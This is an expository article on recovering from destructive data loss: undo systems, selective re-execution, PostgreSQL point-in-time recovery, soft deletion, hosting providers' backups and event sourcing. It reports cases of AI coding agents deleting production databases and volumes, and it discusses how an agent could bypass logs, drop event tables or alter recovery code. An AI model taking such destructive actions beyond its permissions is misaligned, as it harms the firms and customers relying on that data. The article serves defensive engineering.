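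A user may also have acted on something that the repair changes. If she deleted a message after reading it and the replay produces a different text, her reason for deleting it may no longer apply, so the system cancels the deletion, tells her, and lets her decide again. When delivery fails, the sender first gets a notice that the server will keep trying, typically for four hours, and gets a final rejection only after that. An operator who fixes the fault in that time can still deliver the message. The system won't deliver it after the final rejection, because the sender may already have done something else.

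The booking firm could use the same method to undo the agent's change on Monday, which moved every future booking by an hour. When a customer complains on Friday, the firm restores Monday's 02:00 copy, leaves out the agent's change and replays the 2,700 bookings taken since. But one customer may have cancelled on Wednesday because the site showed her 14:00 booking as 15:00, when she couldn't come. Replaying her cancellation would be technically correct, but it would probably remove a booking she still wants. Under Brown and Patterson's rule, the firm would keep the booking and ask her.

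### The costs of system-wide undo

Brown and Patterson tested the system with a simulated load of 10,000 users at the busiest time of day. The system added between 62 and 484 milliseconds to a typical session, from login to logout. The log grew by an estimated 0.45 GB a day for every 1,000 users, excluding junk data written by a software bug. A 120 GB disk could therefore hold about three weeks of history for all 10,000 users.

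Rewinding took just under ten minutes. The storage machine's built-in restore took eight seconds, but it erased all snapshots taken after the restore point, so an operator who rewound to the wrong moment could not have returned to a later one. The slower method first took a snapshot of the damaged system, so the operator could reverse the rewind.

Replay was the weak point because it ran only 1.3 times as fast as the original peak traffic, so twelve hours of peak traffic would take about nine hours to replay. During replay, new mail would wait in a queue, and users could read their mailboxes but not change them. Brown and Patterson attributed most of the delay to opening and closing a connection for every replayed operation, and they expected to reduce it.

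A small firm would find the programming effort harder to accept. The system had about 25,000 lines of code, and the roughly half that was specific to e-mail took one person two months. A booking system would need its own verbs and rules for what to tell customers. The system also kept its snapshots and log on the same storage machine. This was adequate for studying an operator's mistakes on the mail server, but anyone able to erase the storage machine could have erased both.

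The 2003 tests measured speed and storage, but not whether operators recovered better with the tool. Brown, Chung and colleagues (2004) later ran a study with human participants and found that the tool had some benefits for dependability, but that parts of it needed improvement.

### Restarting a program does not restore its data

Other work in the programme dealt with programs that get stuck while their data is still intact. In *Crash-Only Software*, Candea and Fox (2003) proposed writing programs that stop only by crashing and start only by recovering. A program has to survive crashes anyway, and recovery code that runs at every start gets far more testing than code that runs only in emergencies. Crashing can also be quicker than a clean shutdown. In an informal comparison, Windows XP took 48 seconds to restart after a crash and 61 seconds to shut down cleanly and restart.

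Candea, Kawamoto and colleagues took this further in *Microreboot* by restarting single components of a program. On an auction site modelled on eBay, this fixed most of the failures that a full restart fixed, about ten times faster. It was safe because the components stored no lasting data. User accounts, items and bids were in a separate database that the restart did not affect.

For the same reason, a restart can't bring back deleted data. If an agent has dropped the bookings table, the restarted component connects to the same database, where the table is still missing. The separation still helps recovery, because a firm that keeps all its important data in one or two places has less to back up and is less likely to forget something.

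### Removing one bad change and keeping the rest

Rewinding a whole system is a lot of work if an agent changed only 30 rows, and slow if the mistake is a week old, because the firm has to replay everyone's actions since then, even though most were unrelated to the damage. A group at MIT looked for a way to undo only the bad action and its consequences. They were mainly interested in intruders, but the same problem arises with mistakes.

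*Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2010) presented Retro, which does this on a single Linux computer. Retro takes snapshots of the files and records which program read or changed what, and in what order. These records form a graph that connects each action to the later actions that used its results.

An administrator starts the repair by identifying the bad action. Retro restores the files that the action changed and treats the action as if it had never happened. It then finds later actions that read those files. If an action would now receive different input, Retro undoes that action's changes and reruns it with the corrected input. The rerun may affect further actions, so Retro continues through the graph until the remaining inputs match the original ones.

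Comparing inputs saves Retro most of the repair work. Suppose an intruder named Eve adds an account for herself to the password file, and Alice then logs in. Retro checks what the login program needed and leaves Alice's work alone, because her own entry is the same with or without Eve's account. A cruder system would redo Alice's whole session because her login read a file that Eve had changed. In one test, based on a real attack that changed a password, this kind of check reduced the number of programs involved in the repair from 430 to one.

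Kim and colleagues tried Retro on ten scenarios, including deleted files, an altered database and an administrator who installed the wrong browser plugin. Retro repaired six without help. In two others, a person had to confirm that a login session belonged to the attacker, and in the remaining two, someone had to redo some actions by hand. The worst case was a tampered login program, because every later login depended on it.

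Recording so much detail slows the computer down. A website for submitting conference papers handled 15.1 requests a second with Retro and 20.4 without it, and Retro produced about 4 GB of logs a day. With a spare processor core to do the logging, the slowdown almost disappeared. Under the most demanding loads, the same work took about twice as long, and the logs would have filled 100 to 150 GB a day. Repair was fast. Removing one small change took 0.3 seconds when little else had been logged, and 4.7 seconds when the log was 10,000 times larger.

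Retro records which files a program uses, but a booking system may keep every customer's data in the same few database files. *Intrusion Recovery for Database-backed Web Applications* (Chandra, Kim and colleagues, 2011) addressed this with Warp, which tracks individual database queries. Warp keeps old versions of each row and divides tables by the values programs usually search for, such as a customer's name. This lets it determine that a query about one customer did not depend on a change to another's data. It also records what users typed and clicked in their browsers, so it can replay those actions on a corrected page. The website can stay online during the repair.

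An administrator using Warp can supply a corrected version of a faulty program without finding the first bad action. Warp then reruns the past requests that used the program. It repairs data only where a result differs, and traces the effects of each change. Chandra and colleagues used Warp to repair six attacks on MediaWiki, the software behind Wikipedia, without changing MediaWiki's code. Some of the attacks exploited administrators' mistakes, such as giving permissions to the wrong person. Warp reduced the number of requests the server could handle by 24 to 27% and used 2 to 3.2 GB of storage a day.

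Some conflicts need a human decision. If a user edited a page that the attacker had created, removing the attack also removes the page, and Warp asks the user at the next login what to do. A booking firm would face worse conflicts. Suppose that on Tuesday an agent deletes Mr Ortiz's 10:00 appointment, and on Wednesday Ms Lind books the same slot. Restoring his appointment leaves two customers with a valid claim to 10:00, and the firm has to phone one of them. Warp also can't make disclosed information secret again, though it can help identify whose data leaked.

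Later prototypes extended the method. *Recovering from intrusions in distributed systems with DARE* (Kim, Chandra and Zeldovich) tried it across several machines, and *Asynchronous intrusion recovery for interconnected web services* (Chandra, Kim and Zeldovich) tried it across separate web services, even when some are temporarily unavailable. *Rectify* (Matos, Pardal and Correia, 2017) used machine learning to match users' requests with the database commands they caused, which made it possible to remove the effects of bad requests from WordPress and two other common web programs without modifying the programs. A small firm is more likely to be able to use a system like Rectify than one like Retro, which requires a special operating system kernel.

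### From a mistaken operator to an agent

None of these experiments involved an AI agent, so applying their results to agents takes some inference. Restoring a snapshot works the same way when an agent makes the mistake, but what happens between the mistake and the restore can differ.

One difference is speed, since an agent that works through a weekend can make thousands of further changes based on its first mistake. Retro's repair time depended mainly on how many things the bad action had affected, so a late discovery could turn a short repair into a long one. Oppenheimer and colleagues measured repair time from when somebody detected the problem. If an agent carries on as if nothing had happened, the period before detection may well be longer than the repair, and a firm that measures only the repair will underestimate the time from mistake to recovery.

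Repeated errors were a problem before AI agents. An operator at Online shut down three of a group's six servers by giving the same command on each. In another failure there, a faulty upgrade made a program send bad queries to a database, and the program kept retrying until the database was overloaded and every service that used it went down. Oppenheimer and colleagues concluded that slowing the queries after repeated failures would have limited the damage. A firm could similarly limit how many records an agent may delete per minute. This would help against an agent that keeps retrying, but not in a case like PocketOS, where a single request deleted everything.

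Retro and Warp rerun programs during replay, which works best when the same input gives the same output. Warp saves the results of functions that vary from run to run so it can reuse them. A language model given the same task twice may well issue different commands, and some of the new ones may be wrong. After rewinding, a firm is therefore better off replaying the agent's recorded good commands than asking the agent to do the job again.

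Attempts at repair can do further damage. The human operators made only a minority of their errors while fixing another problem, and most during ordinary maintenance. The agents at PocketOS and DataTalks.Club were both trying to fix something when they deleted the databases. Two cases aren't enough to show that agents are worse at this than people, particularly since people often use agents to fix things. Copying the damaged system takes little effort either way, so the firm should do it before anyone attempts a repair, as Brown and Patterson did before each rewind, and keep the copy where the repairer can't delete it.

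An agent's work is easier to record than a human operator's. Oppenheimer and colleagues wanted a tool that would log every change to a system, with the state before and after, who made the change and why. The services they studied relied on notes that operators typed by hand, and the details often contradicted each other. An agent's harness already handles every command as text, so it can save each one with the time and the output. These records could make it much easier to find the first bad action, a task Retro leaves to the administrator.

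A list of commands is not enough to reverse them, however. The command `terraform destroy` doesn't contain the database it deletes, or even its name. The firm still needs a snapshot or a database log to restore the earlier state. It also needs to store the command log somewhere the agent can't change it. Retro's design relies on an intruder leaving the logs and snapshots alone, and a firm can't assume this of an agent that runs with a programmer's full privileges on the same laptop.

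An agent may also bypass the log that replay depends on. Brown and Patterson's proxy records requests that arrive through the mail server's normal interface. If an agent at the booking firm changes the database directly, a similar proxy will not record the change. Suppose the agent corrects 40 prices in the morning and deletes a table in the afternoon. Rewinding to the night before and replaying the customers' bookings would undo the deletion, but it would also undo the 40 corrections. The firm can avoid this by making the agent change prices through the interface its staff use, so that the corrections go into the log along with the bookings.

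## Database logs, point-in-time recovery and soft deletion

Brown and Patterson had to write thousands of lines of code to log their e-mail users' requests. An ordinary database already keeps a log, and a firm can recover from most deletions just by saving copies of it. The firm can use these copies to rebuild the database as it stood a second before a mistake but, unlike Brown and Patterson's system, this method can't leave out the mistake and keep everything that came after.

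### The write-ahead log

When a customer makes a booking, the database first adds an entry to its write-ahead log, a series of files describing every change, and then changes the files that hold the bookings table. According to PostgreSQL's *Write-Ahead Logging (WAL)*, the central idea is that the log entry must be in permanent storage before the data files change. This order lets the database survive crashes, because if the power fails between the two steps, the database can read the log when it restarts and make the missing changes.

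To recover from a crash, PostgreSQL needs only recent log entries. It normally keeps a few log files of 16 MB each and reuses them once their changes have reached the data files. A firm that wants a longer history has to archive the log by setting PostgreSQL to copy each completed file to other storage before reusing it.

A quiet database may take hours to fill a 16 MB log file, and until then the newest bookings are missing from the archive. A timeout makes PostgreSQL close the file early, and PostgreSQL's *Continuous Archiving and Point-in-Time Recovery (PITR)* describes a timeout of a minute or so as reasonable. Each file closed early still takes up the full 16 MB. With a one-minute timeout, the archive could grow by 23 GB a day before compression, although most of that would be empty space for the booking firm.

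### Restoring to 13:59:59

Suppose the booking firm archives its log and, at 02:00 every night, makes a base copy of the database files. At 14:00 an agent drops the bookings table. The firm stops the server and copies what is left of its files, since the newest log entries may not be in the archive yet. It then clears the server, restores the 02:00 copy and sets a target time of 13:59:59. PostgreSQL replays the log in order, adding the bookings made since 02:00, and stops at the target. Staff check the result before letting customers back in.

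Restoring from the nightly copy alone would have lost 300 bookings. With the log, the firm loses only bookings made in the last second before the deletion, and at 25 bookings an hour there were almost certainly none. If the agent had deleted the whole volume, the firm would also have lost the unarchived part of the log. With a one-minute timeout and prompt copying, that part would hold about a minute of bookings, which is 25 / 60, or about 0.4 bookings.

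The base copy must consist of the database's files. An export made with pg_dump, PostgreSQL's usual export tool, won't work because it lacks information that the log entries depend on. The firm can make the copy while the database is running, because replaying the log corrects any inconsistency. An older base copy means more log to replay and a longer outage. The log doesn't cover changes to the server's configuration files, so the firm has to back those up separately.

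If 13:59:59 turns out to be the wrong moment, the firm can try another. After each recovery, PostgreSQL starts a new "timeline", a separately numbered series of log files, so new entries don't overwrite the original history. A firm that restores Monday's version of the database and then realizes it needed Wednesday's can still recover it, provided it has kept the archive.

### What the firm needs before the accident

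The archive must be stored where the agent can't destroy it, so it can't be on the database's own volume. Railway customers can now archive the log to a separate storage bucket. But Railway's *Point-in-Time Recovery* warns that the bucket has no read-only credential, so anyone who can see the settings of a restored database can also write to the original's archive. For an ordinary single-server database, switching the feature off also deletes the archive, unless the customer removes that step from the proposed change.

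The archive must also have no gaps, because PostgreSQL can't replay past a missing file. When archiving fails, PostgreSQL keeps the unarchived files and tries again, and if they fill the disk it shuts down. Railway's PostgreSQL service instead discards log files once 5 GiB is waiting to be archived, which keeps the database online but shortens the period the customer can restore. Either choice is defensible, but customers notice nothing when Railway discards the files, so the firm needs an alarm that goes off when archiving stops.

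The history has to start before the damage, so three days of history would not have covered Monday's time-zone mistake, which was discovered on Friday. Switching archiving on after an accident will not help a firm undo it, because the usable history begins with the first base copy made after archiving is switched on.

Finally, the firm has to know when the damage happened. The agent's saved commands may give the time; otherwise, someone has to search the log. PostgreSQL's manual describes recovery to a particular transaction as impractical because no tool accurately identifies the right one. However, *PostgreSQL Recovery Targets* (Fercot, 2023) shows how to find an accurate target with pg_waldump, which prints the log's entries. PostgreSQL also accepts a named restore point as the target, so a firm could create one before each agent session and avoid the search.

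Even with all this in place, a restore can fail for a mundane reason. In June 2026, a Railway customer described two test attempts to restore a live database into a separate copy (dti13, 2026, *PITR restore drill fails*). The restore couldn't reach the original's backup catalogue. The live database was working normally, so without the test the customer would have discovered the problem during an emergency.

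### Copying back only the missing rows

Rewinding the live database makes sense when the agent has destroyed everything and the firm notices at once. It reverts too much when the damage is partial or old, because PostgreSQL's file-level method can restore only the whole database server, not a single table. It is safer to restore into a second database, leave the live one running, and copy back only what is missing. Railway's point-in-time recovery always creates a second database. Prisma's *Backups*, the documentation of another database host, recommends the same approach for rows deleted by mistake.

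To undo the time-zone mistake, the booking firm would do best to restore two copies of its database, one from just before the agent's change and one from just after. If the agent moved a booking from 14:00 to 15:00 and the live database still has it at 15:00, the firm can safely put back 14:00. If the booking is now at 16:30, somebody has moved it since, and the firm should ask the customer. The second copy also helps with deleted rows, because the agent probably deleted any booking that is in the first copy but not the second, while a booking that disappeared later was probably a genuine cancellation. The 2,700 bookings made since Monday stay where they are, apart from any that now clash with a restored one.

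A restored copy can also run scheduled jobs or contact outside systems automatically. An older edition of *Database Backups*, from Supabase, another PostgreSQL host, tells customers to disable any extensions in the copy that do either. Otherwise the firm might send its customers a week of old reminders while repairing its bookings.

### Atlassian's two weeks

On 5 April 2022, Atlassian, the company behind the project-management software Jira, deleted 883 customer sites in 23 minutes. No AI agent was involved. Staff wanted to remove an old app from those sites, but the team requesting the deletion supplied the sites' identifiers instead of the app's. According to the company's review (Atlassian, 2022), the deletion interface accepted either kind of identifier and gave no warning. Colleagues had reviewed the script but not the list. A first run on 30 sites had worked because its list was correct.

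Atlassian had 30 days of backups that nobody could alter and could restore any data store to a chosen moment. It lost at most five minutes of data, well within its recovery point objective of one hour. But it missed its recovery time objective, and the last of the 775 affected customers did not get their sites back until 18 April.

The delay came from restoring some customers without disturbing the others. Each data store held many customers' data, and most of those customers were still using it. Atlassian could have restored everyone into a new environment, but it had no automated way to put several hundred customers back into the existing one. Engineers had to extract each customer's data from the shared backups by hand.

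The engineers' first method created a new site for each deleted one and took about 70 steps. Each new site had new identifiers, so the engineers had to find and replace the old ones in many other systems, including other companies' apps. Restoring a batch of sites took about 48 hours, and at that pace restoring them all would have taken three weeks. The second method recreated the deleted records under their old identifiers, which removed more than half the steps. It took about 12 hours per site and restored 771 of the 883 sites between 14 and 17 April.

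The deletion had also removed customers' contact details and the site addresses they needed to open a support ticket. Many of them couldn't report the problem, and Atlassian couldn't easily reach them.

The booking firm has the same arrangement on a smaller scale if it keeps all its business clients' data in the same tables. If an agent deletes one hair salon's data, the firm has to restore only that salon's rows while every other salon goes on taking bookings. Marking every row with the client it belongs to, and keeping the original identifiers when copying rows back, makes this much easier. The firm can practise restoring one client's data beforehand, and should keep a list of clients' phone numbers outside the database.

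### Soft-deleted rows, temporal tables and delayed replicas

Atlassian's main remedy was soft deletion, which marks a record as deleted but keeps it restorable. In a booking system, this usually means adding a column for the time of deletion. When someone deletes a booking, the program fills in the time and stops showing the row. Clearing the time restores the booking in seconds and affects nothing else.

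Soft deletion works only if everyone deletes a row by filling in its deletion time. An agent connected directly to the database can still remove the row with an ordinary DELETE. Dropping the table removes every row, including those marked as deleted, and changing a booking's hour overwrites the old value without deleting anything. The firm can prevent some of this by giving the agent a database account that can't delete rows or drop tables, though the agent could still fill in the deletion time on every booking.

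TechRadar (2022) quotes Atlassian's explanation that its script could either mark data for deletion, which is a soft deletion, or delete it permanently, as the law sometimes requires. Staff ran it in the wrong mode, the company said. By November, Atlassian (2022) had since reduced the number of services that could carry out deletions and was preparing a delay before site deletions took effect.

A temporal table keeps the old version of a row whenever someone changes or deletes it, along with the period when that version was current. This covers the overwritten hours that soft deletion misses, and the firm can find the moment of damage with a simple query for when each value changed. The old versions usually sit in the same database, though, where someone with enough rights can drop them too. A host can keep the history out of reach of such commands. In BigQuery, Google's database for analysing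 large datasets, customers can recover changed rows and deleted tables for seven days by default, according to Google Cloud's *Data retention with time travel and fail-safe*.

A delayed replica applies each change after a set interval, such as an hour. If the agent drops a table at 14:00 and someone notices at 14:20, the replica still has the table. The firm applies the pending changes up to just before the mistake, then switches over to the replica. This can be much faster than restoring a large base copy. FromDual's *Artificially Delayed Replication with PostgreSQL* works through an example from July 2026 in which five seconds of data were lost because the operator left some margin before the mistake.

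The person switching over has to set the stopping point before promoting the delayed replica, which means making it the main database. AWS warns that promotion in its hosted PostgreSQL service immediately applies all pending changes, so the dropped table would disappear from the replica too. A longer delay gives people more time to notice a mistake but takes more storage, and an hour's delay would not have helped with an error found on Friday. Like any replica, a delayed one is also lost if the agent's credentials cover both servers.

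### The dropped schema at Railway

In early May 2026, about a week after Railway had explained how it recovered PocketOS's database, another customer lost its database. The business ran science classes for children in Atlantic Canada and kept bookings, customer records and financial data at Railway. Someone or something had issued DROP SCHEMA CASCADE, which deletes a named group of tables and everything that depends on them. The dashboard showed no backup, and within about 20 minutes the customer, docrocket-mad, asked in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* whether Railway had any copy.

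The customer pointed to Railway's account of PocketOS and asked for the same "disaster backups". The answer pinned in the forum was no. At PocketOS, the agent had deleted a volume through Railway, the hosting provider, which had safeguards for that kind of deletion. Here the volume was intact and working. The database had carried out a valid command, and Railway couldn't reverse individual commands for a customer who had set up no backups.

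The customer had copied the database's files before any restart and was trying to reconstruct the data from the write-ahead log still on the volume. The forum lists the case as solved because the customer closed the thread, but the thread doesn't say whether the reconstruction worked. It might well have recovered recent changes, because the log also holds copies of some of the database's pages. Rows that nobody had changed for months would be less likely to appear, since PostgreSQL reuses its old log files.

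The customer wrote that the PocketOS article had made Railway seem to protect more than it did. At least one other customer had asked for the same kind of recovery. After a database was wiped around 27 April, nouvic (2026), in *Production PostgreSQL data loss, need recovery assistance*, asked for point-in-time recovery or a snapshot held by Railway, and learned that neither was available. Railway introduced point-in-time recovery soon afterwards, but customers have to switch it on. In August a programmer ran a tool that compares database designs and gave it the address of the live database instead of a scratch one. The tool emptied the business tables. Railway's automated reply to jguilhermesl (2026), in *data loss on production Postgres, need PITR / volume snapshot restore*, was that the company doesn't recover data lost to "user-initiated actions".

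This limit on the provider's responsibility is awkward for a firm using agents. An agent with a database password can do as much damage with DROP as one with a hosting token can with volumeDelete, but the provider may help only with damage from volumeDelete.

### What managed databases keep by default

Hosts differ widely in how much history they keep by default. The comparison below covers three PostgreSQL hosts, using Railway's guides, the current edition of Supabase's *Database Backups*, and Neon's *History window* and *Manage projects*.

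| Host | History by default | Longest point-in-time history | How precise a restore is | What survives deletion of the project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railway | None | About 4 weeks | A chosen timestamp, once switched on | Only copies the customer keeps elsewhere |
| Supabase | Daily backups, available for 7 days on the Pro plan | 28 days, as a paid extra | One copy a day; with the extra, to the second, with at most the last 2 minutes missing | Nothing |
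| Neon | 6 hours on the free plan, 1 day on paid plans | 30 days | A chosen moment | The whole project, for 7 days |

The entry for Railway is based on its *Back Up and Restore Postgres*, which states that only off-site exports survive the deletion of a project or volume. Railway did recover PocketOS's deleted volume, but firms shouldn't plan on this because Railway's instructions tell them not to expect it.

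Neon keeps one day of history by default, which would cover the deletion at 14:00 but not the time-zone mistake found four days later. The company advises keeping seven days for live systems and charges $0.20 a month for each gigabyte of history, so 5 GB would cost $1 a month. The older edition of Supabase's documentation priced seven days of point-in-time recovery at $100 a month, or $6,000 over five years. If each lost booking cost the booking firm $20, preventing a single loss of 300 bookings in that time would cover the expense.

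Other hosts vary just as much. Databricks' hosted PostgreSQL service keeps seven days of history by default. Prisma makes daily snapshots, but only on days when the database is active, and has announced point-in-time recovery for November 2026. Replit, whose agent deleted SaaStr's live database in 2025, now offers a daily full backup of a live database. Customers have to turn this on too, according to Replit (2026).

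Recovery of deleted projects is also fairly new at some hosts. Neon introduced its seven-day recovery period in December 2025 (*Project recovery, 100 Free plan projects, and MCP quick setup*, 2025). The period does not cover projects set up to comply with HIPAA, the US law on health data, so deleting one is immediate and permanent. Neo4j, which hosts a different kind of database, gives customers 30 days to recover a deleted project (*Delete and restore projects*).

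An agent may be able to shorten any of these periods. On Neon, a single request can set the history length to zero, which switches off point-in-time restores and lets Neon remove the old log. The bookings would remain and the site would work normally, so the firm might not notice until it next needed a restore.

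## Event sourcing, which stores every change

A database log exists to protect the tables, and most hosts keep it for a few weeks at most. In event sourcing, the program instead stores every change as an event in a permanent record, and it can recompute the tables, which hold the current state, from these events whenever it needs them. Fowler (2005) adds in *Event Sourcing* that the events stay in the order the program applied them and last as long as the state itself.

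Bookkeepers have worked like this for centuries. An accountant who finds a wrong entry in a ledger leaves it there and adds a second entry to correct it. The balance of an account is the sum of its entries.

### From events to the current state

Each event changes the state that the previous event left:

state(n) = apply(state(n−1), event(n))

The starting state, state(0), is empty. The function "apply" in the firm's program has a rule for each type of event. For example, a cancellation sets a booking's status to "cancelled". Running "apply" over all the events in order produces the current state, and stopping early produces the state at an earlier moment.

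*An Empirical Characterization of Event Sourced Systems and Their Schema Evolution* (Overeem et al., 2021) draws on interviews with 25 engineers and describes 19 of their systems in detail. It distinguishes commands from events. A command is a request, such as "cancel booking 417", which the program checks against the current state and may refuse. If the program accepts the command, it stores an event, such as BookingCancelled. An event records something that has already happened, so the program doesn't check it again when recomputing the state.

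Searching through events is slow, so the program also maintains projections. A projection is a readable table that the program computes from events, so the firm can delete the table and rebuild it. The list of bookings on the firm's website is one projection, and a count of bookings per month could be another. The program can also save a snapshot of the state and apply only later events to it, instead of starting from the first event every time. Fowler's example is a system that starts each working day from the previous night's snapshot.

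The events for one booking form a stream, numbered from 1, and a program has to supply the next number to add an event. Suppose a customer and an agent both open a booking that has two events, and both try to change it. The first change becomes event 3. The second also arrives with the number 3, so the system rejects it, and whoever sent it has to look at the booking again. This prevents an agent from changing a booking based on an outdated version of it.

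### One booking, four events

Mr Ortiz books an appointment for Friday at 14:00 and later moves it to 16:00. An agent cleaning up duplicates cancels the booking by mistake, and an employee called Dana reverses the cancellation.

| Event | Who caused it | Details stored | Row in the bookings table afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. BookingCreated | Mr Ortiz | Friday, 14:00 | Ortiz, Friday 14:00, active |
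| 2. BookingMoved | Mr Ortiz | From 14:00 to 16:00 | Ortiz, Friday 16:00, active |
| 3. BookingCancelled | Cleanup agent | Reason: duplicate | Ortiz, Friday 16:00, cancelled |
| 4. CancellationReversed | Dana | Reverses event 3 | Ortiz, Friday 16:00, active |

The row is the same after event 4 as after event 2. An ordinary database might store only that row, and nobody could tell from it that an agent had changed the booking.

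Event 2 is easy to reverse because it contains both the old hour and the new one. In Fowler's example, a program can reverse "add $10 to the account" by subtracting $10, but it can't reverse "set the account to $110" without knowing the earlier balance. Dana's reversal also began as a command, so the program could have refused it if another customer had taken the 16:00 slot in the meantime.

Suppose an agent drops the bookings table. The firm creates an empty table and runs every event through the apply function again. Event 1 books Mr Ortiz for 14:00, event 2 moves him to 16:00, event 3 cancels the booking and event 4 restores it. Replaying the other events rebuilds every other customer's bookings, up to the last one made before the deletion. The firm needs no backup for this and loses no bookings, whereas restoring the nightly copy would have lost 300.

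A rebuild also undoes changes that an agent made directly to the table. If the agent moved Mr Ortiz to 17:00 without creating an event, the rebuilt table puts him back at 16:00. The firm can look for such changes by rebuilding the table every night under another name and comparing the two tables. *ESAA* (dos Santos Filho, 2026) describes a program that automates a similar check for software projects run by agents. The program replays the log and computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of the result. A different hash shows that the stored state no longer matches its history.

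Replaying events can repeat messages the firm has already sent to outsiders. If the code that handles BookingCreated also e-mails a confirmation, rebuilding the table would send one for every booking the firm has ever taken. Fowler recommends sending all such messages through a gateway, software that the firm can switch off during a replay. The gateway should also save the answers it gets from other systems. If a price depended on the exchange rate on 5 December, a replay on 20 December must use the earlier rate.

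### What events add to a database log

The write-ahead log would also contain the changes to Mr Ortiz's row, but only as changes to stored values, such as a status going from 1 to 3. Overeem and colleagues consider this the main difference between the two methods, because an event corresponds to something that happened in the business. Some firms try to get events with less work by using change data capture, which turns a database's row changes into a stream. According to arc42's *Event Sourcing*, a reference entry on software design, this yields "row deltas without domain intent". Staff would see that the booking's status changed but have to guess why.

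An event can also record which agent caused it and the reason the agent gave. The reason may be wrong, as it was for Mr Ortiz's booking, but the agent gave it before anyone asked what had gone wrong. The program should take the agent's name from the credential the agent used to connect. If the agent filled in the name, it could enter Dana's by mistake, and the firm would then look for the damage in the wrong place.

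The names and the old values let the firm reverse one agent's work. Suppose the agent that mishandled a time zone on Monday moved 3,000 future bookings by an hour, creating 3,000 BookingMoved events. On Friday the firm searches for the events from that agent's session. If 2,900 of the bookings have no later event, the program can move them back automatically, and staff check the other 100. With a conventional database, the firm would have to restore two copies and compare them. With event sourcing, it could still run the same search in September, long after most hosts would have discarded the database log. By then the appointments would be over, so the firm could correct its records but it would be too late to help the customers who came at the wrong hour.

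Fowler also describes correcting a past event by replacing it and replaying everything that followed. This can work out consequences that a simple reversal misses, such as a loyalty discount that depended on the number of completed appointments. As with Brown and Patterson's replay, though, the problem is that customers may have based later decisions on the wrong data.

A firm could get some of these benefits by keeping ordinary tables and writing each change to an audit log. Arc42 notes that this costs less if the firm needs the history only for compliance. But programmers can forget to write to the log, and the site will still work without the missing entries. In the Talk Python podcast episode *Event Sourcing Design Pattern* (2026), the programmer Chris May compares a history table that nobody checks to a backup that nobody has tested. With event sourcing, a missing event soon becomes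 obvious because the booking doesn't appear on the website.

### What an agent can still destroy

An event log is stored on a disk like any other data. If the booking firm keeps its events in the same PostgreSQL database as its projections, an agent that sends a volumeDelete request destroys both, along with the snapshots. The firm then depends on any copy of the log it keeps elsewhere. If the latest is from 02:00, the firm loses the same 300 bookings as before. The firm can limit this risk by giving the agent a hosting token that can't delete volumes and by keeping a copy of the log in locked storage.

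A command inside the database can also delete the events. Programmers often describe an event log as append-only because their program has no function for changing an event. The database doesn't enforce this convention, so any account with delete rights on the events table can still delete events. Overeem and colleagues point out that in event sourcing, unlike in a blockchain, immutability is "self imposed". Only eight of the 19 systems they describe never changed an event. Three allowed changes at certain moments but kept permanent backups of the earlier version, and the other eight allowed changes without permanent backups.

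The database can stop an agent from changing or deleting events if the agent's account can only read events and insert new ones. These permissions don't restrict an administrator. In PostgreSQL, a table's owner can drop it regardless of other accounts' permissions, and a superuser bypasses permission checks. A trigger (a rule that runs automatically) can reject deletions, but the owner can disable it. Small firms often let their program connect as the owner because it also has to create and alter tables. An agent that finds the program's password can then drop the whole event log with one command.

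An agent with permission only to append can still do a lot of damage. Smits (2026), in *Event stream and source everything*, recommends this permission and calls event sourcing "the only data model that makes AI write access genuinely safe". That claim is too strong, because an agent could append 3,000 valid cancellation events, one for each future booking. The firm could reverse them in minutes, but by then it might have e-mailed 3,000 customers. Smits does want someone to review any action that leaves the service or involves money. A firm can also restrict which types of event an agent may append, and how many it may append in an hour without a person's approval.

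Smits also suggests replacing old events with a snapshot once an agent's changes prove correct. This saves storage, but it is risky because silent corruption looks correct at first. If the firm had discarded its events on Thursday, it could not have used them on Friday to find the bookings the agent moved.

Dos Santos Filho goes further than Smits and doesn't let agents append events. They submit proposals in a fixed format, and a separate program checks each proposal, adds it to the log and makes the change. He tried this on two software projects. The first had nine tasks and produced 49 events. In the second, four agents working over about 15 hours had completed 31 of 50 tasks and produced 86 events. The log took up only about 15 KB, so storage was no obstacle. But the program rejected no proposals in either project, so the trials didn't show whether it would stop a harmful one. The program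 checks a proposal's format and whether the agent may take that kind of action, so it would probably accept a correctly formatted proposal to cancel the wrong booking.

An agent can also do harm by changing the code that interprets old events. Suppose it edits the apply function so that CancellationReversed has no effect. The events are intact, but after the next rebuild Mr Ortiz's booking appears as cancelled. The firm can usually repair this by restoring the earlier code and rebuilding the table. However, if another customer books the 16:00 slot while the table is wrong, the program will store the booking as a genuine event, and correcting the code will leave two people with the same appointment. To prevent this, the firm can test each code change by replaying a copy of the real events, and require a person to approve the change before it goes live.

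The firm also needs to keep the old code. Overeem and colleagues found that none of the systems had an explicit description of how events fit together, because the program's code contained that information. An event whose details read "s: 3, r: 2" is hard to use if nobody remembers what the letters mean.

### What engineers found difficult

Overeem and colleagues reported the drawbacks that engineers described but did not measure the hours or money event sourcing takes. They recruited mainly through online groups for people interested in event sourcing, so teams that had tried the method and given it up were unlikely to take part. Even so, most of the engineers said the added complexity would keep them from using event sourcing everywhere, though none of the systems had gone back to storing only the current state.

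One difficulty is that events last for years while the program keeps changing. Suppose the booking firm's first events contain an hour but no time zone, because all its clients are in one country. When the firm expands abroad, the new code needs a time zone for every booking. The engineers described five ways to handle such a change.

| Technique | What the firm would do about the time zone | Engineers using it | Do the original events survive? |
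|---|---|---|---|
| Versioned events | Add a new event type and handle both types | 2 | Yes |
| Weak schema | Assume the home country's time zone if the field is missing | 11 | Yes |
| Upcasting | Convert each old event to the new format when reading it | 12 | Yes |
| In-place transformation | Rewrite the old events | 5 | No, unless the firm has a backup |
| Copy-and-transform | Convert all events while copying them to a new log | 14 | Only if the firm keeps the old log |

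Upcasting suits a firm that is worried about its agents, because it doesn't require giving anyone permission to alter the log. Rewriting events requires the access that the firm wants to deny its agents, and one engineer mentioned that it risks losing data. Copying was the most popular technique, and it is safe enough if the firm keeps the old log until it has checked the new one.

The engineers disagreed with Fowler about when to start. Fowler writes that it is very hard to add retroactive correction to a system that wasn't built with event sourcing, so a firm that expects to need it should start early. One of the engineers preferred to build every new system without event sourcing and add it once the team understood the business well, because better understanding leads to fewer format changes. Axoniq, which sells event-sourcing software, likewise calls the method "unforgiving of early design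 mistakes", though while advertising an AI assistant that helps to avoid them. A firm that switches late can import its current bookings as the first events but can't recover the changes its old tables overwrote.

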